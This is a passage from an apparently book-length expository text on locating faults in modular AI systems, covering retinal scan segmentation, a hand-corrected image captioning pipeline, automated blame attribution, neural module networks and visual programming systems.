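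A smaller trial with a third make of scanner, from Zeiss, was less conclusive. On 61 scans, retraining the segmentation network with six hand-labelled scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%, or from ten errors to six. Six scans may have been too few to correct the maps, or some of the remaining errors may have come from the classifier. A substitution test, in which the classifier is given correct maps, could have distinguished between these explanations, but it would have required much more labelling because the ophthalmologists marked only three to five slices per scan.

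### What the map leaves out

Each point on the map has only one label, and a finding with no label cannot inform the diagnosis. De Fauw and colleagues chose labels that distinguish the diseases relevant to referral at Moorfields. They acknowledge that other uses might need several labels at each point, or continuous measurements of features such as inflammation. Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the answer, have a similar restriction.

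This restriction seems to have done little harm for the Moorfields referrals, because the single network with access to the whole scan was no more accurate. In two later studies, adding a segmentation stage was associated with better results. In *iERM*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2023) sorted single OCT slices into normal or one of five severity stages of epiretinal membrane, a layer of tissue that forms on the surface of the retina and can distort it. In *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning*, Kaothanthong, Limwattanayingyong and colleagues (2023) sorted slices into seven classes, with and without segmenting them first.

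| Study and test | Measure | Single network | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Fauw and colleagues, original scanner | Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Jin and colleagues, internal test | Accuracy | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| Jin and colleagues, Xi'an | Accuracy | 84.0% | 87.0% |
| Jin and colleagues, Japan | Accuracy | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| Kaothanthong and colleagues | Average sensitivity | 62.6% | 72.9% and 71.4% |

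The gains in epiretinal membrane grading are modest, at about eight more correct images out of 270 in Xi'an and seven out of 117 in Japan. Unlike in the Moorfields system, the second network receives the original scan together with the map. This lets it use details that the map omits, but it also makes faults harder to trace, because a diagnosis need not depend on the map. An error in the map may not explain a wrong diagnosis, since the second network may not have relied on the map, and a wrong diagnosis made with a correct map may have come from something else in the scan. Jin and colleagues judge the system's interpretability still insufficient for clinical practice.

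Kaothanthong and colleagues tried two kinds of segmentation. One replaced each layer with a flat colour, and the other traced the boundaries between layers. Overall accuracy was 93.1% without segmentation, 93.9% with flat colours and 94.8% with boundaries. They suggest that the boundaries helped the classifier learn the texture of each layer, whereas flat colours removed that detail. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weak, because the paper gives two p-values for the comparison between boundaries and no segmentation, 0.0488 and 0.05878, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

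### Whether clinicians catch the errors

A map can be accurate and still mislead its reader, because it does not show how the classifier weighs each finding. Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) tested this with the Moorfields system in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*. Thirty optometrists each diagnosed ten patients without help from AI, ten with the system's diagnosis, and ten with both the diagnosis and the map. The researchers matched the three groups of cases for diagnosis and difficulty, and deliberately included many cases in which the system was wrong or uncertain.

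The optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the system's diagnosis and 68% when they also saw the map. When the system was right, adding the map reduced the number of correct answers from 199 to 174 out of 210. When the system was wrong, the number rose from 25 to 30 out of 90, which was not a significant improvement. The optometrists nevertheless reported trusting the system more when they saw the maps.

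Two cases suggest how the maps misled optometrists. In one, the system correctly classified an eye as normal, but the map marked small areas of epiretinal membrane, and seven optometrists diagnosed that condition. In the other, the system correctly diagnosed the dry form of macular degeneration, but the map marked small pockets as fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and can leak. The people who labelled the training slices had marked even traces of a feature, while the diagnoses reflected only what mattered clinically. The classifier had learned to discount some traces, but the map did not show which ones.

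These results do not predict performance in an ordinary clinic, where the system would be wrong far less often. The optometrists saw the five maps averaged into one, so they could not check whether the segmentation networks disagreed. The study therefore did not test a display of the separate maps, which would have shown them most directly where the scan was ambiguous.

Replacing the classifier with a simple rule makes the second stage readable too. Hogg, Talks and colleagues (2025), in *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring*, used the Moorfields segmentation system to monitor patients being treated for wet macular degeneration. Their best rule classed the disease as active if fluid inside the retina had increased by more than 0.001 cubic millimetres since the last visit, or fluid beneath it by more than 0.002. On 521 pairs of scans from Newcastle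 and Moorfields, the rule was right 95.3% of the time when it classed the disease as stable, compared with 81.6% for decisions in routine care.

An ophthalmologist then reviewed the maps for the 57 cases that the rule got wrong and routine care got right. In 18 of the 37 Newcastle cases, the map showed fluid in places that were obviously anatomically wrong. All 18 involved at least one poor-quality slice. The 20 Moorfields cases had no such striking errors. Most of the mistakes in the Moorfields cases arose because the network varied in how much of a thickened retina it labelled as fluid, which is hard to spot on a single map.

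Some Moorfields maps also wrongly marked fluid near the surface of the retina, but the simple rule helped to show that these mistakes didn't cause the wrong decisions, because the volumes were too small. This is easy to infer when the second stage compares a volume with a threshold, and much harder when it is a neural network. Because the reviewer examined only cases already known to be errors, we can't tell from the review how often a busy clinician would notice a bad map, or how often a strange-looking map accompanies a correct decision.

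Some faults are visible only in the scans themselves. *Practical Challenges for the Implementation of AI-Based Image Analysis in Ophthalmology Research* (2026), a report on a Swiss project involving several eye centres, describes software that places a measuring grid over the macula. In pilot data, the grid was clearly off-centre in 40 of 600 scans, so the software assigned measurements to the wrong regions. This was not apparent from the numerical results. Users could see the fault when they reviewed the scans manually, but they could not move the grid and had to exclude those eyes. They could correct segmentation errors, but only one slice at a time.

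Commercial systems can also display a map without making clear whether it contributed to the answer. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) studied a product that maps the fluid it finds and scores disease activity from 0 to 100. The manufacturer lists separate models for the map and the score but does not disclose the details of the processing, so a doctor who finds a mistake on the map cannot tell whether it affected the score.

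In that study, the score helped identify possible errors. Accuracy against senior specialists' judgements was 88.6% when the system made a recommendation for all 412 eligible examinations. It rose to 92.3% when the researchers left the 21.6% of examinations with intermediate scores to a human. They chose the cut-offs using the same patients, so the gain may be smaller in other patients. Among the examinations not left to a human, the system still missed 20 of the 119 that needed an injection.

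## An image captioning pipeline repaired by hand, one part at a time

Nushi and colleagues studied a system that writes captions for photographs and measured how much of the final error came from each part, which the building and eye studies had not established. They paid people to correct one part's output at a time, then ran the rest of the system again.

The system is primitive by current standards. In *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014) reported that human judges rated its captions as good as or better than a person's 34% of the time. *CapArena* (2025) found that the best models now match or surpass people at writing detailed captions. The older system is still useful for studying faults, because people can read what passes between its parts.

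### From photograph to caption

The first component, the visual detector, lists words that probably belong in the caption and gives each a score between 0 and 1. It chooses from the 1,000 most common words in the training captions, which include verbs and adjectives as well as nouns.

The second component, a language model, builds sentences from those words and passes on the 500 most likely. It never receives the photograph and has learned only which sequences of words are common in captions. For example, "running" follows "horse" more often than "talking" does.

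The third component, the caption reranker, picks one of the sentences based on how likely each one is, how long it is, how many objects it mentions and how well it matches the photograph.

Fang and colleagues trained the three components separately, but they trained each later component on the output of the one before it. The language model learned to produce captions from the words that the detector had found, including its mistakes. They then fitted the reranker's weights to lists of sentences from the language model. Each later component could therefore adapt to the recurring errors of the previous one.

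### Correcting one component's output

Nushi and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of images with human-written captions. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Workers first rated the system's original captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it an overall score of 4 or 5, and 57.8% passed.

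Workers then corrected the output of one component. The researchers put the correction back into the system, let the later components run as usual, and had workers rate the new caption in the same way.

The correction differed from part to part:

- For the detector, workers looked at the photograph and added or removed words.
- For the language model, workers saw only the sentences, because the model has no access to the photograph either. They marked sentences that were badly written or described something implausible, such as a cat playing a video game, and the researchers deleted those sentences.
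- For the reranker, workers saw the photograph with its ten highest-ranked captions and chose up to three. The caption with the most votes became the new answer.

Correcting all three components and rating the results cost at most $1,850.

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
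| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three components | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker. The substitution test showed they were wrong, even though they knew the system well and could read every interface. This result is good evidence that splitting a system can help people find its weak points. It is also evidence that reading the parts is not enough to find them.

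However, the gains do not rank the components by how faulty they are, because the three corrections were not equally thorough. Workers could delete bad sentences from the language model's list but could not write better ones, so the 1.5-point gain shows the value of filtering the list rather than improving the language model. The reranker's correction was much more powerful because it let people who could see the photograph choose the final caption themselves.

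Even so, reranking could help only if the list contained a good caption. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found nothing suitable among the ten. Either those failures started earlier in the pipeline, or the reranker left a good caption out of its top ten.

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from correcting everything. On average, the components interact only a little, and the system looks nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. A manager deciding where to spend money needs this average, but it is a poor guide to any particular caption, because corrections that reinforce each other on some photographs and interfere on others can leave the average almost unchanged. Nushi and colleagues do not report results for correcting two components together, so we can't tell which components account for the remaining 1.6 points.

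### The blender and the teddy bear

One caption read "A blender sitting on top of a cake", but the photograph contained no blender. The detector had wrongly listed "blender", though with a score of only 0.57. The language model used it in an odd sentence, which it ranked 108th of 500. The reranker then picked that sentence despite the word's low score.

Nushi and colleagues use this case to illustrate entanglement. Each component made a mistake, but how much each mistake mattered depended on what the others did. The false word would have done no harm if the reranker had chosen a sentence without it, and the reranker could not have chosen the blender sentence if the detector had left the word out. The share of blame assigned to each component can also depend on the order in which the mistakes are corrected.

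In another photograph, a teddy bear wearing glasses sat on a keyboard. The detector's list included "teddy", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", but also "computer", with a score of 0.91. The caption, "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", was nearly right. Workers removed "computer", and the remaining words received the maximum score of 1. The new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear", although the photograph showed no person.

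This is a non-monotonic error, because the caption got worse when the detector's list improved. Captions rarely describe teddy bears in glasses, so the language model added a person to wear them. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, suggest that the correction caused this by raising the score for "glasses", a correct word whose low score of 0.63 had helped keep the caption sensible.

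Nushi and colleagues attribute the poor results from correcting activities to the same kind of interaction. The language model sometimes produced nonsense, such as "A woman holding an office", when it was given the right verbs. But the fall from 57.8% to 57.1% is a net loss of only seven photographs in 1,000, which could be chance variation in the ratings. There was also less to correct, because about 80% of the activities on the detector's lists were right, compared with 44% of the objects. The figures support the weaker conclusion that correcting the activities did not help.

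The corrections could not fix every fault. For one photograph, the detector had correctly listed a horse, but the scene was so unusual that none of the language model's sentences described it. Another photograph showed a guitar, but the system's vocabulary did not include that word, so one component could not pass it to the next. The eye map had the same limit with disease signs it had no label for.

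The later components also stayed as they were during these tests. With retraining, the language model might have learned to make better use of accurate word lists. Wu and colleagues offer a way to separate the possibilities by dividing the final error into three parts:

- Upstream error comes from information that the earlier model has lost or distorted, so that even the best possible later model could not recover it.
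- Downstream approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to use the information it receives. For example, a model that can only separate classes with a straight line gains nothing from better data if the true boundary is curved.
- Downstream estimation error arises when the later model could use the information in principle but has too few training examples to learn how.

Retraining may reduce the estimation error, but it can't restore lost information. Suppose two models feed a third, and the weaker of the two is right on some cases that the stronger one gets wrong. If engineers replace the weaker model with one that makes exactly the same predictions as the stronger, that component improves, but the third model loses the information that the weaker model provided on those cases.

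Engineers often assume that improving a system's modules always improves the whole system. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), which is about choosing a model for each part of a larger system, makes this assumption for its analysis. The assumption makes the problem much easier to solve, and it was roughly right on average for the captioning system, but it fails in the teddy bear example.

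### Predicting a bad caption from the parts

Component outputs can also help predict bad answers. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, tested this on the same 1,000 photographs using decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. Always predicting a satisfactory caption would be right 57.8% of the time. A tree that used the objects and activities in the photograph was right 59.7% of the time, and one that used workers' assessments of the components was right 71.1%.

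Part of that advantage was built in, because one of the assessments was the number of top ten captions that workers had liked. A fairer comparison used only data from the system itself. A tree based on the components' confidence scores was right 67.8% of the time, against 62.8% for one based on the detected words. When the researchers trained a separate tree for each topic, such as kitchens or baseball, both kinds of tree were right about 78% of the time.

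The analysis did find a specific fault to investigate. The detector listed a cat for 20% of the photographs, but only 3.8% contained one. Nobody retrained the detector to see whether removing these false detections would improve the captions.

### Whether a learned component can be wrong

Kästner and colleagues say that blame is hard to assign because there is no specification, meaning a statement of which outputs are correct for each input. They compare the captioning system with tax software that has three parts. One part calculates income, another uses that figure to calculate deductions, and the last writes the tax return.

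If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income part, since the deductions part correctly processed the number it received. Repairing the income part may expose an existing bug elsewhere that the wrong figure had been hiding. An engineer can find the faulty part by checking whether each part applied its rules correctly to its own inputs.

A learned component has no such rules to break. Engineers use machine learning for captions because nobody can write down what makes a caption correct. People disagree about individual captions, and everyone expects the model to get some wrong. A detector can meet a 95% accuracy target and still list a blender that isn't there. Engineers can use the target to judge whether the detector is good enough overall, but not whether it caused the error in a particular caption. Kästner and colleagues conclude that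 engineers can judge how well a learned model fits its purpose, but not whether it is correct in the way that tax software is.

The argument applies more strongly to the language model than to the detector. There is no correct set of 500 sentences for the language model to produce, whereas a photograph either contains a blender or does not. But the detector's task also involves judgement, because it learned from captions, which tend to leave out things in the background. Its target is therefore the words a person would mention, and the workers who corrected its lists had to make the same judgement.

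A simulator can compute the heat flow through a wall, and an ophthalmologist can usually identify the tissue at a point in the eye. If designers choose quantities like these for the interfaces between components, they can at least check whether a value is right, which is part of what a specification provides.

Kästner and colleagues also concede that ordinary software often has weak specifications or none. In their example, one blog add-on replaces ":]" with a smiling face and another replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast. Each works alone, but if the first runs before the second, it turns the ":]" at the end of the weather tag into a face and the forecast never appears. Software engineers call this a feature interaction. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) finds similar problems in AI systems that companies have deployed. It classifies 150 incidents into 23 kinds of failure according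 to where components interact.

Kästner and colleagues advise engineers to expect interactions between components and decide in advance how to settle them. If several parts of a driverless car propose different speeds, for instance, the car can always take the lowest. They see the caption reranker as a rule of this kind, learned from data. If the earlier components often insert people who are not in the image, the reranker might learn to rank sentences containing "person" lower. That would improve the captions but make the system harder to repair. After an engineer had fixed the earlier components, the reranker would keep ranking those sentences lower until someone retrained it.

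### Assigning blame automatically

Hand correction is slow, and it needs people who can tell what the correct output would be. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) proposes a method that works without knowing the correct output. It alters an input in a way that should not matter much, such as adding fog to a photograph, and checks whether each module's output changes more than it should.

The checks are called metamorphic relations. They are used to test, among other systems, the camera system of a railway maintenance vehicle, in which an object detector finds signs and signals and passes them to five classifiers that read them. When fog is added, the detector should report no new objects. The objects it still finds should keep the same labels, and their bounding boxes should overlap almost completely with the original ones. A classifier only has to give the same label as before.

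SETA counts a run as a system failure if any module breaks one of its relations. Each module's failure contribution is then:

failure contribution = (system failures in which the module broke a relation) / (all system failures)

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives each module's share of the blame. Suppose 100 runs fail. The detector breaks a relation in all 100, and the speed-sign classifier does so in 50. Their failure contributions are 1 and 0.5, so the detector gets two thirds of the blame and the classifier one third.

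These numbers fit at least two explanations. The fog may make the detector draw a box that cuts off part of the sign, so the classifier misreads it. In that case, fixing the detector would also fix the classifier's errors. Or the classifier may be unable to read signs through fog even when the box is right, and would need fixing too. An engineer could tell which explanation is right with a substitution test, by giving the classifier the correct box and running it again.

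The score also can't show that a module's errors are harmless, because any broken relation counts as a system failure. A module's score rises even when its error has no effect on what the vehicle does. The published algorithm also adds to a classifier's count if it runs on the original image but not on the altered one. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the speed-sign classifier never runs, but the failure is still partly attributed to it.

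Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the railway system with simulated weather, blur and noise. Only two of the five classifiers ran during the tests. The detector had the highest score for every kind of alteration reported. For fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The checks may partly explain this, since the detector had to satisfy several conditions and each classifier only one. The scores are also hard to interpret as shares of blame, which should add up to 1, because they add up to 0.85 for fog and 0.25 for one kind of noise.

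In a second test, three image classifiers ran in parallel, so no errors could pass between them. SETA estimated each one's accuracy from how often its answers stayed the same, and the estimates were within two percentage points of the true values. It rated a small custom network least accurate, at 81.3%, but VGG16 was slightly worse, with a true accuracy of 79.8% against the custom network's 80.0%. That mistake is tiny. A more general weakness is that the method misses errors when a classifier gives the same wrong answer every time.

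In a third test, the researchers altered photographs containing text and checked whether a text-reading program still gave nearly the same result. The results are for individual photographs, so they show how stable the program is but not which part of it is at fault. The researchers did not plant a fault in a known module in any of the three tests to see whether SETA would find it, nor did they repair the module with the highest score to see whether the system improved. They acknowledge that the scores show correlation, not cause.

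Correlation has the same limits in ordinary software. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) lists three situations that correlation handles badly. Two faults may each be enough to cause the failure, one fault may cause it before another can, or a later step may hide a fault's effects. The third happens in the captioning system whenever the detector lists a false word and the reranker chooses a sentence without it.

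Their tool changes pieces of the program and reruns the failed test. A piece's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other pieces that must change along with it to change the result. For the blender caption, the detector's responsibility would be 1 if correcting its list alone changed the caption, and 1/2 if someone had to correct the reranker too. On a standard set of real bugs, the tool ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than tools that score the effects of such changes statistically.

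*MoDitector* (2025) describes a similar intervention in driving software. The experiment added random errors to one module at a time in simulated drives that had gone safely. With errors of moderate size, at most 17% of the runs ended in failure, so a score that treats every module error as a system failure would considerably overstate the danger.

*MoDitector* also evaluates each module relative to the inputs it received. For example, if the perception module places a car a metre too far left, the method accounts for that metre when evaluating the next module's prediction of where the car will go. It attributes a crash to a module only if that module made errors shortly beforehand and the others did not. It therefore excludes cases like the blender caption, in which several parts go wrong together.

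Those cases remain the hardest. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests each suspected module against records of the drive instead of blaming whichever one produced an abnormal output. This method usually identifies the faulty module. Most of its errors are mix-ups between neighbouring modules, often because a fault in an earlier module first becomes visible when the car plans its path or steers.

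## Question-answering networks built from modules

Fang and colleagues trained each part of the captioning system for its own job. Neural module networks also have parts with readable names, but researchers usually train these parts together, with feedback only on whether the final answer was right, not on each part's output.

These networks answer questions about a picture or judge whether a statement about it is true. According to *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, a review by Berlot-Attwell (2021), the system learns small networks, called modules, and assembles them differently for each question. It could then answer a question about black dogs by combining a module that finds dogs with one that recognizes black things, even if no training question involved both.

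Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use the example "All the dogs are black". A parser translates the statement into a program:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The program runs from the innermost brackets outwards. Before it starts, an object detector proposes 36 boxes in the picture that may contain objects. If the picture shows one black dog and one brown dog, the modules should work as follows:

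| Module | Receives | Passes on | Correct output here |
|---|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | The boxes and the word "dogs" | A probability for each box | High for both dogs |
| filter[black] | Those probabilities and the word "black" | A new probability for each box | High for the black dog only |
| count | A probability for each box | A number | 2 for all dogs, 1 for black dogs |
| equal | Two numbers | The probability that they match | Close to 0 |

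The counts are uncertain. Suppose the first count is 2 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, while the second is 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. They match if both are 2 or both are 1, so the equal module returns 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the network answers "false".

A person can find some faults by reading the program as well as the values. Berlot-Attwell notes that the parser in the first module network followed fixed rules and inserted spurious terms in roughly 10–20% of questions from one collection. It turned "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into "be(people, likely)", from which no module could have answered the original question.

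### Predicting failures from the intermediate steps

Researchers often described module networks as interpretable without testing the claim on people. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, using CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes with questions that take several steps to answer.

The study compared two versions of a module network with MAC, a non-modular network. One version learned from expert programs that specified which module to use at each step. The other had to work out its own sequence of modules from the questions and answers. In both, most modules pass on a heat map that marks the relevant parts of the picture. MAC also works in steps and shows which words and areas of the picture it attends to, but it uses the same all-purpose unit at every step.

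Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each model's intermediate steps on 200 examples from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a second test, they saw 100 examples that each model had answered correctly and 100 that it had answered wrongly. Without seeing the final answer, they had to predict whether the model had succeeded. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on CLEVR | Clarity | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval |
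|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, with expert programs | 96.5% | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6% to 61.4% |
| Modular, without expert programs | 93.0% | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8% to 69.2% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6% to 63.4% |

People clearly found the modular networks easier to follow, but the evidence that this helped them predict failures is much weaker. Their predictions beat guessing by more than chance could easily explain only for the version without expert programs. That version's lead over MAC was 12 cases in 200, which could be luck.

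The version with the highest clarity score had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to imitate the experts' programs, so its own programs looked intuitive but may not have reflected how it reached its answers. The gap between the two modular versions could also be chance, but a similar problem arose with the Moorfields system. When optometrists saw its tissue maps, they trusted it more and made more mistakes.

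Even a success rate of 62.5% would be of little use for catching errors, because failures are rarer in actual use than they were in the test. Suppose readers are right 62.5% of the time about successes and failures alike, and the network answers 93% of questions correctly. Of 1,000 answers, 70 would be wrong. Readers would flag 44 of those and 349 correct answers, so only about one flag in nine would point to a failure.

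The display also left out part of the calculation. At each step the network runs every module and averages the results, giving nearly all the weight to one module. The workers saw only that module. When Hu and colleagues forced the network to use only the top module, the accuracy of the version without expert programs dropped to 90.0%. So the answers to a few questions in every hundred depended on modules that the display didn't show.

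### Checking modules against their names

A module may not do what its name implies, even when its step looks clear. Subramanian and colleagues therefore measured module-wise faithfulness, the degree to which each module performs its intended operation. They used NLVR2, a collection of statements that are each true or false of a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. The researchers gave the networks the correct programs so that parsing mistakes would not count against a module.

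A selected box counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with one that an expert drew. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If find[dogs] selects four boxes, and two of them correctly mark the only two dogs, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the object detector didn't always propose a suitable box.

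The network with the most flexible counter judged 71.2% of statements correctly, compared with 71.7% for LXMERT, the model without modules on which the researchers based it. The modular network's faithfulness F1 was only 0.11. Across all the examples pooled together, about 7% of the boxes its modules selected were correct.

In the dog example, the photograph showed two dogs, one of them not black, and the network correctly answered "false". But its find module missed a dog because it had merged finding with filtering. With only black dogs returned, the two counts would be equal and the rest of the program, working as intended, would answer "true". Something later in the program must therefore also have departed from its intended job, which makes this another case of compensating errors. Subramanian and colleagues point out that merged steps also make it hard to tell which module caused a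 wrong answer.

### How a flexible module takes over

The flexible counter receives the find module's probabilities and a description of what each box looks like. It combines the descriptions, weighted by the probabilities, and passes the result through a small neural network. This gives it enough information to recognize objects as well as count them. In one example, the find module gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but the counter still returned the correct number, three.

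Training does not discourage this, because the network is rewarded for a correct answer regardless of which module performed each step. Once the counter can produce the right number from poor probabilities, the find module gets little feedback for improving those probabilities.

The simplest remedy is a counter that only adds up the probabilities. It learns nothing and has no access to the picture, so its total can be 2 only if the earlier modules' probabilities add up to 2. But this counter is too crude, because it counts a dog twice if two overlapping boxes contain it, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. The graph counter is a compromise that learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes. It still has no access to the picture, and it has fewer than 300 adjustable numbers.

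Another remedy is to supervise the modules' outputs. Before the main training, Subramanian and colleagues trained the find and filter modules on a different collection of photographs in which people had marked the objects. They penalized the modules for selecting the wrong boxes as well as for giving the wrong answer.

The last remedy was to blank out the other words before computing each word's representation. Modern language models normally represent a word in a way that also reflects the words around it. In "red car", the representation of "car" may carry the information that the car is red, so find[car] can learn to find only red cars, which is the filter module's job. This is a form of leakage, in which an interface carries more information than its name implies. With ordinary representations, find[llamas] selected no llamas in one photograph, presumably because the word "eating" had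 led it to look for llamas that were eating. It found the llamas when the other words were blanked out.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adding counter | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph counter, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph counter, supervised modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph counter, isolated words, supervised modules | 68.7% | 0.47 |

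The most faithful version lost 2.5 points of accuracy. Its gain in faithfulness depends on the scoring method. The flexible counter scores 0.11 and the most faithful version 0.38 when all the boxes are pooled, compared with 0.39 and 0.55 when scores are averaged over each use of a module. By either method, the most faithful version scores well above the flexible counter but far below the ceiling.

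The scores also show where errors remain. The find module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the collection, but 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. An engineer could reasonably respond by collecting more pictures of rare objects. The researchers did not test whether this, or giving the counter correct boxes, would improve the answers.

Similar problems appeared in a module network that answers questions about written passages. To find the longest touchdown in a report of a football game, one module should find all the touchdowns and another should pick the longest. Without the second module, the first has to do both jobs. The modules' faithfulness score measures how little probability they gave to the correct words, so lower is better. Supervising the modules' outputs improved this score from 11.2 to 6.5, and the F1 score for the answers rose slightly, from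 65.3 to 65.7. Leaving out the sorting and comparison modules gave a worse faithfulness score of 8.4.

By contrast, removing a module that could extract an answer straight from the passage made a network trained without example programs more faithful. Its faithfulness score improved from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better), but its answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

### Faithful modules and unfamiliar questions

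If modules do what their names imply, they should still work when a question combines them in a new way. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on photographs, using three kinds of unfamiliar program, including ones longer than any in training. The faithful networks did no better than the others, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

The result was very different on written passages. The researchers trained a network on questions that required finding a maximum or checking whether one number was greater than another, then tested it on questions that required minimums and less-than comparisons. They supplied the correct programs in both cases. Supervising the modules raised the F1 score for the answers from 32.3 to 78.3.

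A likely reason is that both kinds of question use the same module to find numbers. If that module has been trained only on questions about maximums, it can return just the largest number and the answers will still be correct, but that output is useless for finding the smallest. Supervision trains the module to return the right numbers whichever operation follows. But this result comes from one split of one collection, designed around operations that share modules, so it does not outweigh the results on photographs.

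Berlot-Attwell describes CLOSURE, another test of unfamiliar combinations, whose questions are made from the same kinds of parts as CLEVR's. One module network failed on these questions even when researchers supplied the correct programs. Supplying the programs is a substitution test on the parser, and the failures remained, so the modules must have caused at least some of them. Given the correct programs, a redesigned network that passed less information between modules was nearly perfect on all but one family of questions. Berlot-Attwell cautions that the redesign also changed several other things, so passing less information may not explain the improvement.

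### Programs that call ready-made models

Most later systems do not train the parser and modules together. *Visual Programming* (2022) introduced VisProg, in which a large language model writes a program that calls existing vision models, for example to find an object or answer a simple question about part of a picture. In *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation* (2023), a language model writes the program in Python. These systems can use ordinary code to count, so the counter cannot learn to find the dogs itself.

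Researchers have traced VisProg's errors by reading its programs and intermediate outputs. *Visual Programming* inspected about 100 examples for each task. On GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, incorrect programs were the leading cause of error and affected 16% of the examples. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) inspected 100 examples from each of three collections, including GQA, but found that most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. The language models that write the programs may have improved between the two studies.

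The 2025 study also optimized the vision models, the part it had attributed errors to. Their errors fell by 6 percentage points on GQA, 7 on a second collection and 24 on a third, and accuracy rose by 6, 7 and 26 points. The close match is good evidence that the diagnosis was right, although 6 points in a sample of 100 is only six questions. On the third collection, accuracy rose by more than the vision errors fell, so the optimization must also have had some other effect.

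*Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compares three systems on difficult CLEVR questions after replacing their vision models' outputs with correct values from the records used to generate the pictures. In VADAR, the paper's own system, several language-model agents write a library of functions and then programs that call them. The other two systems, ViperGPT and VisProg, use a fixed set of functions written by people.

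| System | Accuracy with real vision models | Accuracy with correct vision outputs | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADAR | 53.6% | 83.0% | 63% |
| ViperGPT | 26.2% | 42.6% | 22% |
| VisProg | 31.2% | 39.9% | 13% |

Better vision models would help VADAR a great deal and VisProg very little, at least on these questions. Most of VisProg's errors remained when its vision was perfect, so they came from the programs or the functions available to them. Reading VisProg's code reveals one specific, fixable fault. Its function for finding what is behind an object crops the part of the picture above the object, but what appears above an object is often not behind it. The contrast with the GQA results suggests that which part of a system is weakest depends on the questions, since most GQA questions need only one step of reasoning.

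A readable program can still be wrong when its answer is right. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, had experienced programmers grade 100 programs that had answered correctly. They judged 77 to be fully correct. (The paper's abstract gives a larger share of incorrect programs, 33%.)

To catch such programs, Panagopoulou and colleagues used unit testing, a software engineering method that checks code on inputs whose correct outputs are known. One model writes descriptions of pictures and the answers a correct program should give, and another generates the pictures. The system writes five programs for each question, runs each on five test pictures and keeps the one that passes most often. When the chosen program gave the correct answer, the program itself was fully correct in 86 cases out of 100. Accuracy was on average 11.4 points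 higher than with a single program, but only 5.2 points higher than with the most common answer from five programs, so about half of the gain came from having more programs to choose from. The tests were right only 75% of the time.

The method tests whole programs rather than individual lines. *VDebugger* (2024) records how every variable changes as the program runs, to help locate the faulty line. One model uses this record to identify the error, and a second rewrites the code. The researchers trained both models partly on correct programs into which they had inserted errors, so the faults were known.

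### When the main model can see the picture too

*Visual Program Distillation* (2024) notes that even a correct program of this kind cannot recover if a vision model returns a wrong output. Many newer systems avoid this by giving the main model the picture as well as the tools, so that it can crop or enlarge part of the picture, inspect the result and decide what to do next. But a model that can see the whole picture may not need the crop, just as the flexible counter did not need the find module.

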